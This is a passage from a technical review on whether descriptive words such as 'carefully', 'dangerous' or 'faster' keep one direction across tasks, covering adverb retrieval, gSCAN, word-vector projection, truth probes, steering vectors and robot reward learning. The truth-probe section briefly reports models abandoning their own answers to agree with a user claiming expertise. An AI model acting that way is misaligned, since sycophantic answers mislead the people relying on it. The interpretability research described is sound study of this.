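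When Moltisanti and colleagues built the recipe dataset, they removed "infrequent and too generic" adverbs, such as "carefully". They also removed words for feelings, such as "happily", and subjective words, such as "beautifully".

This was a sensible choice for a dataset about visible changes. It also tells us that people who were looking for adverbs with visible effects didn't expect "carefully" to be a useful one. But it was a decision about what to include, and no experiment tested the word. They did not train a model on "carefully" and find that it failed, or ask annotators whether they agreed about which clips were careful. The word may vary too much between actions. It may also be consistent but hard to see in a clip that lasts eight seconds on average, especially if the narrator means that the cook was paying attention. (Some adverbs don't describe the motion at all, as Lee and Camboim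 de Sá (2025), in *Adverbs Revisited*, illustrate with "Stupidly, he danced", which tells us nothing about how he danced.)

The omission means that a designer can't cite the scores as evidence that "carefully" would transfer from one task to another. The scores cover words that researchers chose partly because their effects are easy to see.

### Newer video models

More recent systems do better without special training on adverbs. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, started with a large model that accepts both text and video. They trained it for less than an hour on 20,000 sets of three sentences, with no video. In each set, two sentences roughly match and the third is misleading, such as "the doorman closes door" when the others say he opens it. To test adverbs, they gave the model a clip and its verb, and checked whether the clip's embedding was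 closer to a sentence with the correct adverb or to one with the opposite adverb.

The model was right for 74.8% of clips in the VATEX collection and 76.8% in MSR-VTT, up from 57.4% and 56.6% before the extra training. The one-matrix method scored 64.2% on VATEX, and the best version of its successor scored 67.5% on VATEX and 70.5% on MSR-VTT.

This model embeds the whole sentence instead of using a separate matrix or vector for "slowly", so the adverb's contribution can differ for every verb. The accuracy figures don't show how much it differs. They also don't rule out the look-up problem, because a model trained on a lot of text has learned which adverbs usually go with which verbs. Moltisanti and colleagues found that the look-up table scored 75.2% and 72.3% on their own test splits of the same two collections.

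Robotics researchers have studied adverbs less. According to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), many models that turn images and instructions into robot movements use language mainly to specify the goal. Their designers assume that a model that predicts movements accurately will also preserve the distinctions expressed in words.

### Shades of meaning in images

Image researchers had already raised the same problem with adjectives. In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman (2015) argue against what they call the "one model per word" assumption. "Open" can describe a door that is ajar or a stretch of countryside. Even among shoes, it can mean open at the toe or at the heel. Researchers usually took a majority vote among annotators and treated disagreement as noise, but Kovashka and Grauman treated it as information.

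They chose 12 attributes of shoes and scenes that they expected people to interpret differently. For each attribute, about 195 workers read the same dictionary definition, saw no example pictures, and gave yes-or-no labels to 50 images each. This produced a table of workers and images that was about 80% empty. The method fills it in by assuming that

label of image j by worker i ≈ aᵢ · vⱼ

where vⱼ lists how strongly each of 50 hidden factors is present in the image, and aᵢ lists how much each factor influences the worker. One factor might correspond roughly to an open toe and another to an open heel. Workers with similar lists form a group, and each group's interpretation is a "shade" of the word. The method found between five and ten shades per attribute. It then adapted the majority-vote classifier to each group.

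For "open", accuracy at predicting a worker's own labels rose from 66.5% with one model for everybody to 74.6% with shades. For "rustic", it rose only from 66.7% to 67.4%. The average over all 12 attributes rose from about 65% to 68%. Training a separate classifier for each worker from scratch did worse than the single model, at about 62%, because each worker supplied only about ten training labels.

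Some of the groups might reflect coincidence, as might the personal senses in film recommendations. Kovashka and Grauman could check this because they had asked workers to explain some of their labels in writing and had not used the explanations as input to the method. At the numbers of shades the method chose, explanations were more alike within its groups than within groups based on the images' appearance.

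Because the labels are yes-or-no, the shades can still mix changes of standard with changes of dimension, such as whether "open" refers to the toe or the heel. Kovashka and Grauman point out that asking which of two shoes is more open would remove only the changes of standard. For example, one person may find a shoe browner because it is closer to chocolate, and another because it is closer to gold. In *Fine-Grained Visual Comparisons with Local Learning*, Yu and Grauman (2014) object similarly to using one ranking per word, since the visual cues that matter are rarely the same for every pair. Their system learns a new ranking for each pair from similar pairs in the training data.

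Each of these experiments also covers only one kind of image, either shoes or scenes. The shoe images used the attribute "open", defined by gaps and spaces, while the scene images used "open area", defined by unobstructed passage or view. The researchers had therefore separated the two most different meanings of "open" by hand before the experiments began.

### The same property with different evidence

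A word can keep its meaning across objects and still need a different visual model for each. *Inferring Analogous Attributes* (Chen and Grauman, 2014) gives the example of "fluffy", which means much the same thing for a dog and a towel, although a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel look different. For a reward system, this would resemble a change of dimension, because the direction that works for towels would be wrong for dogs.

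Chen and Grauman found that training a separate classifier for each combination, such as fluffy dogs, worked worse than training a single classifier for all categories, because many combinations had too few examples. Their alternative trains the fluffy-dog classifier on every category but penalises mistakes on dogs more heavily, so examples of towels help without outweighing those of dogs. These classifiers usually outperformed the single one.

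Only about a quarter of the combinations had enough images even for this. For the rest, the method estimates a classifier from the others. A classifier is a list of weights, one for each visual feature. The method approximates the weight on feature d, for category n and attribute m, as

w(n, m, d) ≈ O(n, 1) A(m, 1) C(d, 1) + O(n, 2) A(m, 2) C(d, 2) + …

Each term represents one hidden pattern, with separate numbers for how strongly the category, the attribute and the feature take part in it. With only one pattern, the system estimates a missing weight by simple analogy. If a texture feature has weight 0.6 for spotted cats, 0.3 for spotted dogs and 0.4 for striped cats, then its weight for striped dogs should be 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.2. With several patterns, the system can combine evidence from many categories and attributes. Chen and Grauman report that the inferred classifiers performed about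 as well as those trained on labelled examples of the combination.

This resembles the constant rule that Geach proposed for "good". A reward system could use the same approach to estimate a direction for "careful" in a new task from the directions of "careful" in old tasks and of other words in the new one. All the tasks would have to share a feature space, and the words would have to relate to each other in the new task as they did in the old ones. A system trained on handling eggs and glasses, where "gentle" and "careful" point the same way, might wrongly assign them the same direction in proofreading.

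### Learning "cautiously" in a grid world

None of these studies shows whether a failure comes from the word or from the learner. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, ruled out the word as the cause by inventing the meanings themselves. In their benchmark, gSCAN, an agent on a small grid receives commands such as "walk to the red small circle cautiously" and must produce a sequence of actions. "Cautiously" always means looking both ways before each step, by turning left, right, right, then left. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is correct.

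The training data contained more than 300,000 demonstrations, but very few with "cautiously". The network scored 0% on new commands with the word after one example, 0.5% after five, 2.0% after ten and 4.6% after fifty. In another test, the network had seen "while spinning" and "pull" more than 66,000 times each but never together, and it combined them correctly 22.7% of the time.

gSCAN also includes a clean test of a comparison class. During training, circles of one particular size were never the target of a command that used the word "small". In the test, a circle of that size was the smallest on the grid, so "the small circle" referred to it. The network scored 35%. When the command also gave the colour, it scored 53%, which is about what it would get by picking at random between the two circles of that colour.

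In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues tried a network that passes information both ways between the command and the grid.

| Test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No new combinations | 97.7% | 99.95% |
| "Small" for a circle never called small before | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| "Cautiously" after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

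The new network almost solved the change of standard but made no progress on the adverbs. It ended in the right place on 98% of the "cautiously" commands but didn't move there in the right manner. Qiu and colleagues note that these adverbs mean the same thing whatever is on the grid. The failure therefore came from the learner rather than the word, as it did with the robot in the mirror-image kitchen.

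The largest later gain came from teaching the network more adverbs. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) describes a network divided into modules and trained with 150 additional invented adverbs. After five examples of "cautiously", it scored almost 80 percentage points higher than the baseline, and it gained 55 points on "pull while spinning". The modules alone helped with "cautiously" but gave no clear improvement on "pull while spinning". Many of the invented adverbs were of the same type as "cautiously", so the network had already practised something very similar. A designer who wants a robot to learn "carefully" from a few demonstrations may have to teach it many other adverbs first. Real adverbs also don't follow fixed rules, unlike the invented ones used here.

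## Directions for concepts in word vectors and language model activations

The networks in the grid-world experiments had to learn "cautiously" from a handful of demonstrations. Models trained on text learn such words from a great many sentences, and researchers have found directions in these models that seem to correspond to danger, size or truth. If one direction for "dangerous" correctly ranks animals, jobs and storms by danger, a designer might be able to extract it and reuse it in many tasks.

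### A line from "safe" to "dangerous"

A word embedding gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used an embedding called GloVe, whose vectors each have 300 numbers. To build a line for danger, they chose three words for one end ("dangerous", "deadly", "threatening") and three for the other ("safe", "harmless", "calm"). They subtracted each safe word's vector from each dangerous word's vector and averaged the nine differences to get the word direction ψ. A tiger's danger score is ψ · φ, where φ is the vector for "tiger".

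ψ isn't fitted to ratings or to any one category, so each category is a new test of the same direction. Grand and colleagues ran 52 such tests, each pairing a category such as animals with a feature such as danger. For each test, 25 people rated every item, usually 50 in all, from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the correlation r between the scores and the average ratings, and the share of item pairs that both put in the same order. Neither measure depends on the overall level of danger in a category, so a change of standard between animals and weather can't affect them.

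| Feature | Category | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Weather | 0.79 | 80% |
| Danger | Mythological creatures | 0.72 | 78% |
| Danger | Cities | 0.71 | 77% |
| Danger | Animals | 0.60 | 70% |
| Danger | Professions | 0.45 | 64% |
| Danger | Sports | 0.38 | 63% |
| Speed | Animals | 0.36 | 62% |
| Speed | Sports | 0.03 | 52% |
| Cost | US states | 0.02 | 54% |
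| Cost | Clothing | −0.09 | 47% |
| Cost | Cities | −0.16 | 47% |

The danger line worked in all six categories. The speed line's results were not statistically significant in either of its two categories, and the cost line did no better than chance in any of its three. Disagreement among the raters can't explain most of the failures. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves typically put 88% of pairs in the same order.

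The result for danger is encouraging because the person at risk has a different role in each category. A dangerous animal hurts people it encounters, a dangerous profession hurts the people who work in it, and a dangerous city hurts its residents and visitors. Fauconnier and Turner would expect "dangerous" to call up a different scene each time, yet one line gave a roughly correct order in every case. This fits the idea that "safe" depends on a more stable quantity, such as expected harm to people. The result doesn't cover cases like "dolphin-safe", where dolphins are at risk rather than people.

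### Why speed and cost might fail

A low correlation could mean either that a word changes its meaning between categories or that the method found a poor direction. In the clearest example, the direction for size agreed well with ratings of animals (r = 0.67), but the direction for weight did not (r = 0.07). People know that large animals are mostly heavy, so a change in the meaning of "heavy" is unlikely to explain the low correlation. A fixed word vector has to cover every use of a word, and "heavy" also describes rain, traffic and metal.

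The same could be true of "fast", which also describes dyes and sleepers. A second possibility is that the dimension itself changes. A fast sport might be one in which the players run quickly, the ball flies quickly or the play rarely stops, and Pustejovsky's theory leads us to expect this kind of variation. For cost, people may write "cheap" most often when they are looking for bargains in expensive places. These are conjectures, and the experiments do not show which are correct.

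Some of the danger line's success may also come from tracking evaluation, the good–bad dimension that Osgood found, since "deadly" and "threatening" are unpleasant words and "harmless" and "calm" are pleasant ones. "Calm" also describes weather, which may have helped make weather the category with the highest correlation. A reward built on such a line could penalise a vaccination for being unpleasant.

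The direction also depends on which words define it. The nine differences behind each line were far from parallel, with an average cosine of 0.53 between one difference and the mean of the other eight. A direction built from "safe" and "dangerous" alone could therefore be quite different from one built from "harmless" and "deadly". Words from both ends are also necessary, since the median correlation over the 52 tests fell from 0.47 to 0.06 when Grand and colleagues used words from only one end.

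The main limitation for rewards is that all the items are nouns. The vector for "tiger" reflects what people write about tigers in general, so it is the same for a tiger asleep in a cage. But a reward for handing over a cup has to compare two ways of handing over the same cup. Grand and colleagues suggest that future work could place verbs on lines built from pairs of opposite adverbs, which would be closer to what a reward needs.

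### Directions inside a language model

Language models represent the same word with different vectors in different contexts. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector called its activation, which depends on the text before it. "Fast" therefore gets one activation in "the car is fast" and another in "the dye is fast". The last token's activation can also carry information about the whole text, so researchers can use it to look for properties of the whole text, such as whether a statement is true.

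According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. In its simplest form, an activation h is a fixed vector plus a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept's direction, researchers collect texts with and without the concept. They can subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other, or they can fit a vector w and a constant b so that

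σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. A classifier of this kind is called a probe. It uses the same σ as the Bradley–Terry model, but scores one text instead of the difference between two behaviours.

Probes can succeed for the wrong reason, just as a look-up table that ignored the video did well at guessing adverbs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this in the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, by comparing them with a classifier trained only on the wording of statements. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, this classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, which is no better than guessing. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, so something other than wording must have carried over from numbers to Spanish.

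### Whether truth has one direction

Researchers have studied transfer most for the concept of truth, and they disagree about it. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each dataset to tell whether the model's answer was correct. Probes trained on three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, but those trained on biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

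Azizian and colleagues also tried keeping the old directions and refitting only the coefficients, the approach a shared reward vocabulary relies on. For each dataset, they built the best probe they could from a weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes, choosing the weights on labelled examples from the new dataset. This probe still performed worse than one trained on those examples without this restriction. A change of dimension would produce this pattern. However, "orthogonal" may overstate the separation. In the 3,584-dimensional space they used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap.

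*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer across five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but failed on cases in which the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In those cases, probes for ordinary truth had about a 0.55 chance of ranking a random honest response above a random dishonest one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

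In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labelled true statements as violations. A probe trained on this data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked them in the wrong order. The probe had presumably found a direction for truth, but the labels had reversed its sign.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues correctly conclude that poor transfer between two domains doesn't prove that they share no direction, because training may have failed to find a shared one. But the joint probe had seen examples from every domain on which they tested it, so it could have done well for the same reason that the average of ten unrelated directions does. In a harder test, Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and accuracy dropped substantially.

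The two studies may also disagree because Ying and colleagues mostly asked whether a statement was true, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model had answered correctly. Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how hard the question is for it.

Ying and colleagues did find a much better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. It takes account of how much the activations in the test domain actually vary along each direction:

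cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

Here a and b are the two domains' probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of numbers in the activations varies together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the fire exit example, too, the relevant cosine depended on how much the exits varied in labelling and in force. The formula requires the new domain's own direction, so a designer can use it to explain a failure but would have to collect new labels to predict one.

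The differences between a direction's versions in different domains seem to be more than noise. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared how the truth directions for different categories of fact are arranged in 14 small language models, and found some agreement in all 91 pairs of models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that instructing a model to judge correctness also changed the geometry of its truth directions and how well they generalised.

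### Two causes of failed transfer

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why a concept's direction can fail in a new context. First, the direction may reflect something that merely accompanied the concept in training. If most harmful requests in the training data were disguised as role-play, a probe for harm may have learned to detect role-play. Second, the model may represent the concept differently in different contexts, so no single direction works for all of them.

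Statisticians have methods for finding a single direction that works equally well in every training context, and these can remove features that accompany the concept only by accident. But if the concept itself differs between contexts, this remedy conflicts with the one needed, because a single direction discards information that each context needs. In the earlier examples, the robot that learned "turn left" under the name "safer" had picked up an accidental feature, while the cupboards and fire exits show a concept that differs between contexts.

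The method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns a shared direction w₀ and a residual for each context z. It starts with a free vector w_z for the context and removes the part that points along w₀:

r_z = w_z − ((w_z · w₀) / (w₀ · w₀)) w₀

The residual r_z is then at right angles to the shared direction. CARE rescales both to length 1 and estimates the probability that an activation h from context z contains the concept as

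σ(w₀ · h + r_z · h + b)

When the context is unknown, it drops the residual and uses the shared direction alone, with a separate constant.

This resembles the earlier split of the cupboard and exit arrows, except that CARE gives both parts the same length. In that two-dimensional example, CARE would give force and labelling equal weight, when force should have three quarters the weight of labelling. With thousands of dimensions, the fit has many more ways to compensate for the equal lengths.

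Training minimises a loss built from cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the method gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × (cross-entropy of the full prediction) + λ₂ × (cross-entropy when the residual predicts alone) + λ₃ × (penalty for uneven performance)

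CARE averages the first two parts over the contexts. The first part trains the shared direction and the residuals together, and the second stops the residuals from becoming useless. The third part is optional and applies only to the shared direction. One version of it penalises the gap between the loss in the worst context and the average loss. On validation data, this version made the shared direction about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, while another version made it about 13 points less accurate. Karlekar and colleagues chose the weights λ, which can be zero, using validation data that resembled the training data.

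### Reversing the correlation

They tested the method on three concepts. The first was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, with simple and complex sentences as the two contexts. The second was whether a request is harmful, with direct and disguised requests as the contexts. The third was whether a statement about a social group is toxic, with each group as a context.

For the first two concepts, the researchers constructed the shift. They chose training examples in which the context strongly predicted the answer, such as a set where 95% of the harmful requests were disguised and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They then tested the probes on data with the same correlation, no correlation, and the reverse correlation. A probe that had learned only to detect disguise would score 95%, 50% and 5%, respectively.

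| Concept and model | Standard probe, same correlation | Standard probe, reversed | CARE's shared direction, same correlation | CARE's shared direction, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | 94.5% | 46.5% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 94.6% | 33.6% | 95.9% | 44.5% |
| Harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 94.1% | 37.2% | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Singular or plural, GPT-2, layer 10 | 93.2% | 19.2% | 99.4% | 84.5% |
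| Singular or plural, Gemma-2B | 92.5% | 9.2% | 94.3% | 68.5% |
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | 92.9% | 7.2% | 99.0% | 79.4% |

The standard probe scores very well until the correlation changes. In Gemma-2B, it then loses 48 points on harmful requests, while CARE's shared direction loses less than ten. The shared direction did much worse in Qwen2.5-7B, where its accuracy under the reversed correlation was about chance or slightly below. All of these models are small and far from the best of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

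Adding the residuals didn't help with recognising harmful requests after the correlation was reversed. In Gemma-2B, the full prediction scored 96.7% with the original correlation and 43.4% with the reversed one. The residual for disguised requests probably encoded that such requests are usually harmful, which was true only in the training data.

Nothing about what counts as harmful changed in this experiment. It therefore tests the first cause of failure and not the second.

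Another result casts doubt on whether knowing the contexts produced most of the improvement. Karlekar and colleagues retrained CARE on the singular–plural data after randomly flipping a share of the context labels. Flipping half of them leaves the labels with no information about the context, but the shared direction still scored 75.0% on the reversed test in Ministral-3B, compared with 77.6% for correct labels. In GPT-2, its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%. Karlekar and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared direction is stable. But the standard probe scored 7.2% in Ministral-3B, so most of CARE's advantage there must come from a part of its design or training other than the context labels.

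### Contexts that did not contribute to the direction

For toxicity, Karlekar and colleagues trained on statements about eight groups and tested on statements about five others. CARE's shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of the 15 comparisons, which covered each of the five test groups with three combinations of model and layer.

They also tested the directions for harmful requests on 400 new requests, half of them harmful and half disguised. In Gemma-2B, the shared direction classified 79.7% correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. In Qwen2.5-7B, its lead was only about three points.

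These results support a shared direction more directly than the constructed shifts do. But the contexts are fairly similar, since an insult about one group often resembles an insult about another, while careful carrying and careful proofreading have much less in common.

### Swapping the residuals

To find out whether the residuals carry part of a concept's meaning, Karlekar and colleagues gave each example the residual from the wrong context and measured how much accuracy fell:

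swap cost = accuracy with the correct residual − accuracy with the other context's residual

In the example of cupboards and exits, if the system has learned both arrows correctly, the exit arrow orders every pair of exits correctly and the cupboard arrow orders 59% of them correctly. Using the cupboard arrow for exits therefore lowers accuracy by 41 percentage points. If "safer" had the same arrow in both tasks, the swap would not change accuracy.

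The researchers tried this on data whose structure they had designed. They used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added a concept to them in four ways. Swapping the residuals barely reduced performance when a shared direction carried all of the concept, and reduced it slightly when the residuals carried some extra information. Performance fell much more when the residuals partly opposed the shared direction, or when the two contexts had conflicting directions and nothing useful in common.

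In that last case, a standard probe scored 54% and one version of CARE scored 96%. This is the closest these studies come to a test for a change of dimension, and a designer could use it to find which words need a separate direction for each task. But Karlekar and colleagues used it only on this partly artificial data. On real data, a residual might also encode how common the concept is in its context, and swapping it would then reduce accuracy even if the meaning were identical. Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative examples in every context would reduce this risk.

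### When the effect depends on the new task

Researchers can use a direction to recognise a concept, or add it to a model's activations while the model writes to see whether the text changes as expected. They call a direction used in the second way a steering vector. Results from 2026 on whether steering vectors transfer are mixed.

The most positive results concern confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to state how confident they were of answering a question correctly. They asked each question in 11 ways and subtracted the average activation when stated confidence was low from the average when it was high. They then averaged these differences over many questions. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty.

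They learned the vector only from mathematics problems and applied it to general-knowledge questions and to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 4% at the most negative strength to 76% at the most positive. Mistral-7B showed a similar range, but Qwen2.5-7B ranged only from 58% to 69%. Even vectors not restricted to mathematics moved Qwen's confidence by only 12 to 22 points on the same three datasets, so the small effect was partly due to the model or the questions rather than the transfer.

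Stated confidence is a favourable case because the model produces the same kind of number whatever the subject. It differs from the chance of being right, and its direction was almost at right angles to the direction that predicted accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04. In a separate comparison, the cosine between the directions for the two concepts depended on the prompt. It was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. A designer who finds that two words have similar directions in one task cannot assume that they will in the next.

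Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that the effect of steering vectors varied with the model and the questions. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and looked for vectors that would make the model mention the hint in its written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on a set of very hard science questions. In the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, they had almost no effect.

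The figures of 26 and 6 points each come from a vector tested on the same dataset it was learned on, so the drop between them does not show that transfer failed. When Nguyen and colleagues applied vectors from one dataset to another, they worked about as well as vectors learned on the test dataset itself. The effect depended mainly on the test dataset and hardly at all on the dataset the vector came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering did nothing on two datasets, but vectors learned on them still worked on the science questions.

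A single weak result in a new task is therefore hard to interpret. Finding out whether a direction has lost its meaning requires comparing it with a direction learned and tested in the new task. If both perform poorly there, a different direction for the word won't help much.

Their work also shows that a vector can transfer between datasets despite low cosine similarity. The vector from the reasoning puzzles worked on other datasets, although it pointed in a different direction from their own vectors. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that even within single datasets, seven styles of training prompt gave vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, and these vectors performed about equally well. Two tasks can thus have different directions for the same word that have similar effects in practice.

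### Agreement between examples

Even on the dataset it came from, a steering vector may work for most examples and push others the wrong way. Braun wanted to know whether the training examples could predict this. He took 36 behaviours, one of which was preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each example had two possible answers, such as taking 10 dollars today or 100 dollars in a week. For each example i, he subtracted the activation for the second answer from the activation for the first, which gives a difference dᵢ. The steering vector s is the average of these differences over 250 examples. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the separate differences and the vector:

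agreement = (1/n) × [cos(d₁, s) + cos(d₂, s) + … + cos(dₙ, s)]

Suppose there are only two examples. If their differences are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.98. If their differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is still (1, 0), but it describes both examples poorly, and the agreement is only 0.45.

In Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found that behaviours with higher agreement had more reliable steering vectors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports the same pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. Agreement correlated with how strongly the vectors changed the models' answers, with r between 0.63 and 0.82 depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the variation within each group of activations, correlated about as strongly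 with these changes.

To see why, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial data containing a direction they had chosen. Agreement was higher when the average difference was closer to the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.90). Low agreement may therefore mean that the examples were too noisy to reveal a direction that exists. They also note that their evidence is correlational, so a third factor could cause both high agreement and successful steering.

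Neither study measured agreement across tasks, but the calculation would be easy to adapt to reward words. A researcher could collect pairs of behaviours in which one is more careful than the other, then compute agreement within each task and over all tasks together. With the arrows for cupboards and exits, and no noise, agreement would be 1 within each task and 0.8 for the two combined. Noise would lower all three figures, so the gap between separate and combined agreement is more informative than any one figure.

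## Robot experiments that give each phrase one direction

Agreement between examples would be easiest to compute on pairs of robot behaviours labelled with a phrase describing how they differ. Yang and colleagues collected such pairs to teach robot arms what phrases like "move faster" mean. Their system gives each phrase one direction, and it is the best evidence so far that this approach can work.

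### Learning what a remark means

The researchers used three set-ups. In the simulator Robosuite, an arm picks up a cube near a bottle. In the simulator Meta-World, an arm pushes a button. In the third set-up, a real arm takes a spoon from a hook above a pan. For each one, they chose a few features, such as the speed of the arm's hand or its distance from the pan, and wrote phrases for more and less of each. A language model reworded these phrases, which gave between 496 and 660 sentences per set-up. The researchers then paired recorded trajectories and matched each pair with sentences describing how the second differed from the first.

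A neural network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ, and a language model called T5 turns each sentence l into a vector ψₗ. Training adjusts both to reduce the alignment loss

−log σ(ψₗ · (φ_B − φ_A))

The loss is 0.31 when the dot product is 1 and 1.31 when it is −1. A second term keeps the vectors from growing long, so the system has to reduce the loss mainly by adjusting their directions. Because ψₗ depends only on the sentence, "move faster" has the same vector whether the motion is high and slow or low and quick.

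The arrow pointed the right way for 84.9% of examples in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, on trajectories and sentences that the system had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%. With T5 fixed and only the trajectory network trained, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%. The new sentences were rewordings for the same few features, such as "move at a higher speed" for "move faster". The results therefore show that the system can handle new wording and new motions, but these tests did not include new qualities. The figures also combine all the phrases, so accuracy for "faster" alone may have been higher or lower.

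### From a remark to a reward

A user who says "move farther from the stove" has watched one trajectory and wants a different one. The system represents the wanted trajectory as φ + ψₗ, an imagined improvement that no recorded motion has to match. It then fits a reward r to two kinds of preference, using the Bradley–Terry model for both. First, the user prefers the imagined trajectory to the real one:

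P(improvement preferred to original) = σ(r(φ + ψₗ) − r(φ))

Second, the user could have asked for something else, such as more speed, and didn't. For any unchosen phrase m, the system assumes that the user would have gained less from it:

P(improvement l preferred to improvement m) = σ(r(φ + ψₗ) − r(φ + ψₘ))

The system samples several unchosen phrases for each remark, so a single remark supplies several comparisons.

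If r is linear, so that r(φ) = w · φ, then φ cancels and the two probabilities become σ(w · ψₗ) and σ(w · (ψₗ − ψₘ)). A remark then gives the same information about w whatever the robot was doing. If a user says "faster" to a slow arm and "slower" to a fast one, and the two phrases have opposite directions, a linear reward can't satisfy both remarks. Yang and colleagues instead use a neural network for r, which can learn that this user likes a medium speed. The direction for "faster" stays fixed, but whether more speed increases the reward depends on how fast the arm is already moving.

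In simulation, learning from both kinds of preference worked better than learning from either alone. But the simulated users tended to mention the feature with the most reward left to gain, as the second formula assumes, while real people may mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

Ten people then taught the real arm, once with remarks and once by choosing between pairs of trajectories, answering 20 queries each way. Ratings were 23.9% higher on average for the method that used remarks, and people answered 11.3% more quickly with it, even though they had to type. Nine people found remarks time-efficient and one said the same of pairwise choices, but eight found pairwise choices convenient, compared with six for remarks. This is good evidence, from a small group, that people can use such a vocabulary to teach one arm one task. The written instructions had suggested remarks such as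 "move faster" and "avoid the pan better", so participants had a reason to stay close to the features that the system used.

### Whether "faster" crosses from one set-up to another

Speed was a feature in all three set-ups, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing whether "faster", learned with the cube, also works with the button. They don't say outright that they trained a separate network for each set-up, but the details suggest it. The arm's readings of its own position consist of 25 numbers in Robosuite, 20 in Meta-World and 22 on the real arm. The real arm also takes commands of seven numbers instead of four, and each set-up has its own training and test data. So "faster" probably has three directions, in three unrelated spaces.

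The version with a fixed T5 gives "move faster" the same vector in every set-up, but its accuracy is about nine points lower. The phrase could still mean different things if each set-up has its own trajectory network, because each network can learn to place a different quantity along that vector. To test whether the meaning stays the same, the set-ups would have to share the trajectory network too.

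Even a successful transfer would cover an easy case, since "faster" referred to the speed of the hand in all three set-ups. The researchers fixed that meaning by generating the sentences from measured features. Their Meta-World sentences for hand speed include "Press the button faster", which a user might say to get the button pressed sooner. But a fast-moving arm that takes a roundabout route can press the button later than a slower arm that takes a direct one. The training data can't show whether a person would mean a faster hand or an earlier press.

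"Better" is a harder case in the same data because, like Geach's "good", it follows a constant rule but its measurement depends on the object. "Lift the cube better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon" both refer to success at the task. The researchers measured that success by the arm's closeness and grip, or else by the cube's height in the first task and by whether the spoon had left its hook in the second.

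Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model only handles remarks about objects in its training data. A robot that has learned "farther from the pan" may have no usable direction for "farther from the kettle". *GIFT* handles new objects by using a language model to infer what the user was trying to achieve. The robot then matches each new situation to a training situation that is equivalent for that purpose. In four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or by general similarity of meaning. The method transfers one user's learned reward rather than the direction of a phrase.

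### Goal words in new tasks

"Open the drawer" states a goal, and "gently" describes how to reach it. Several language-based rewards have worked in new tasks or places, but mostly with words that state goals.

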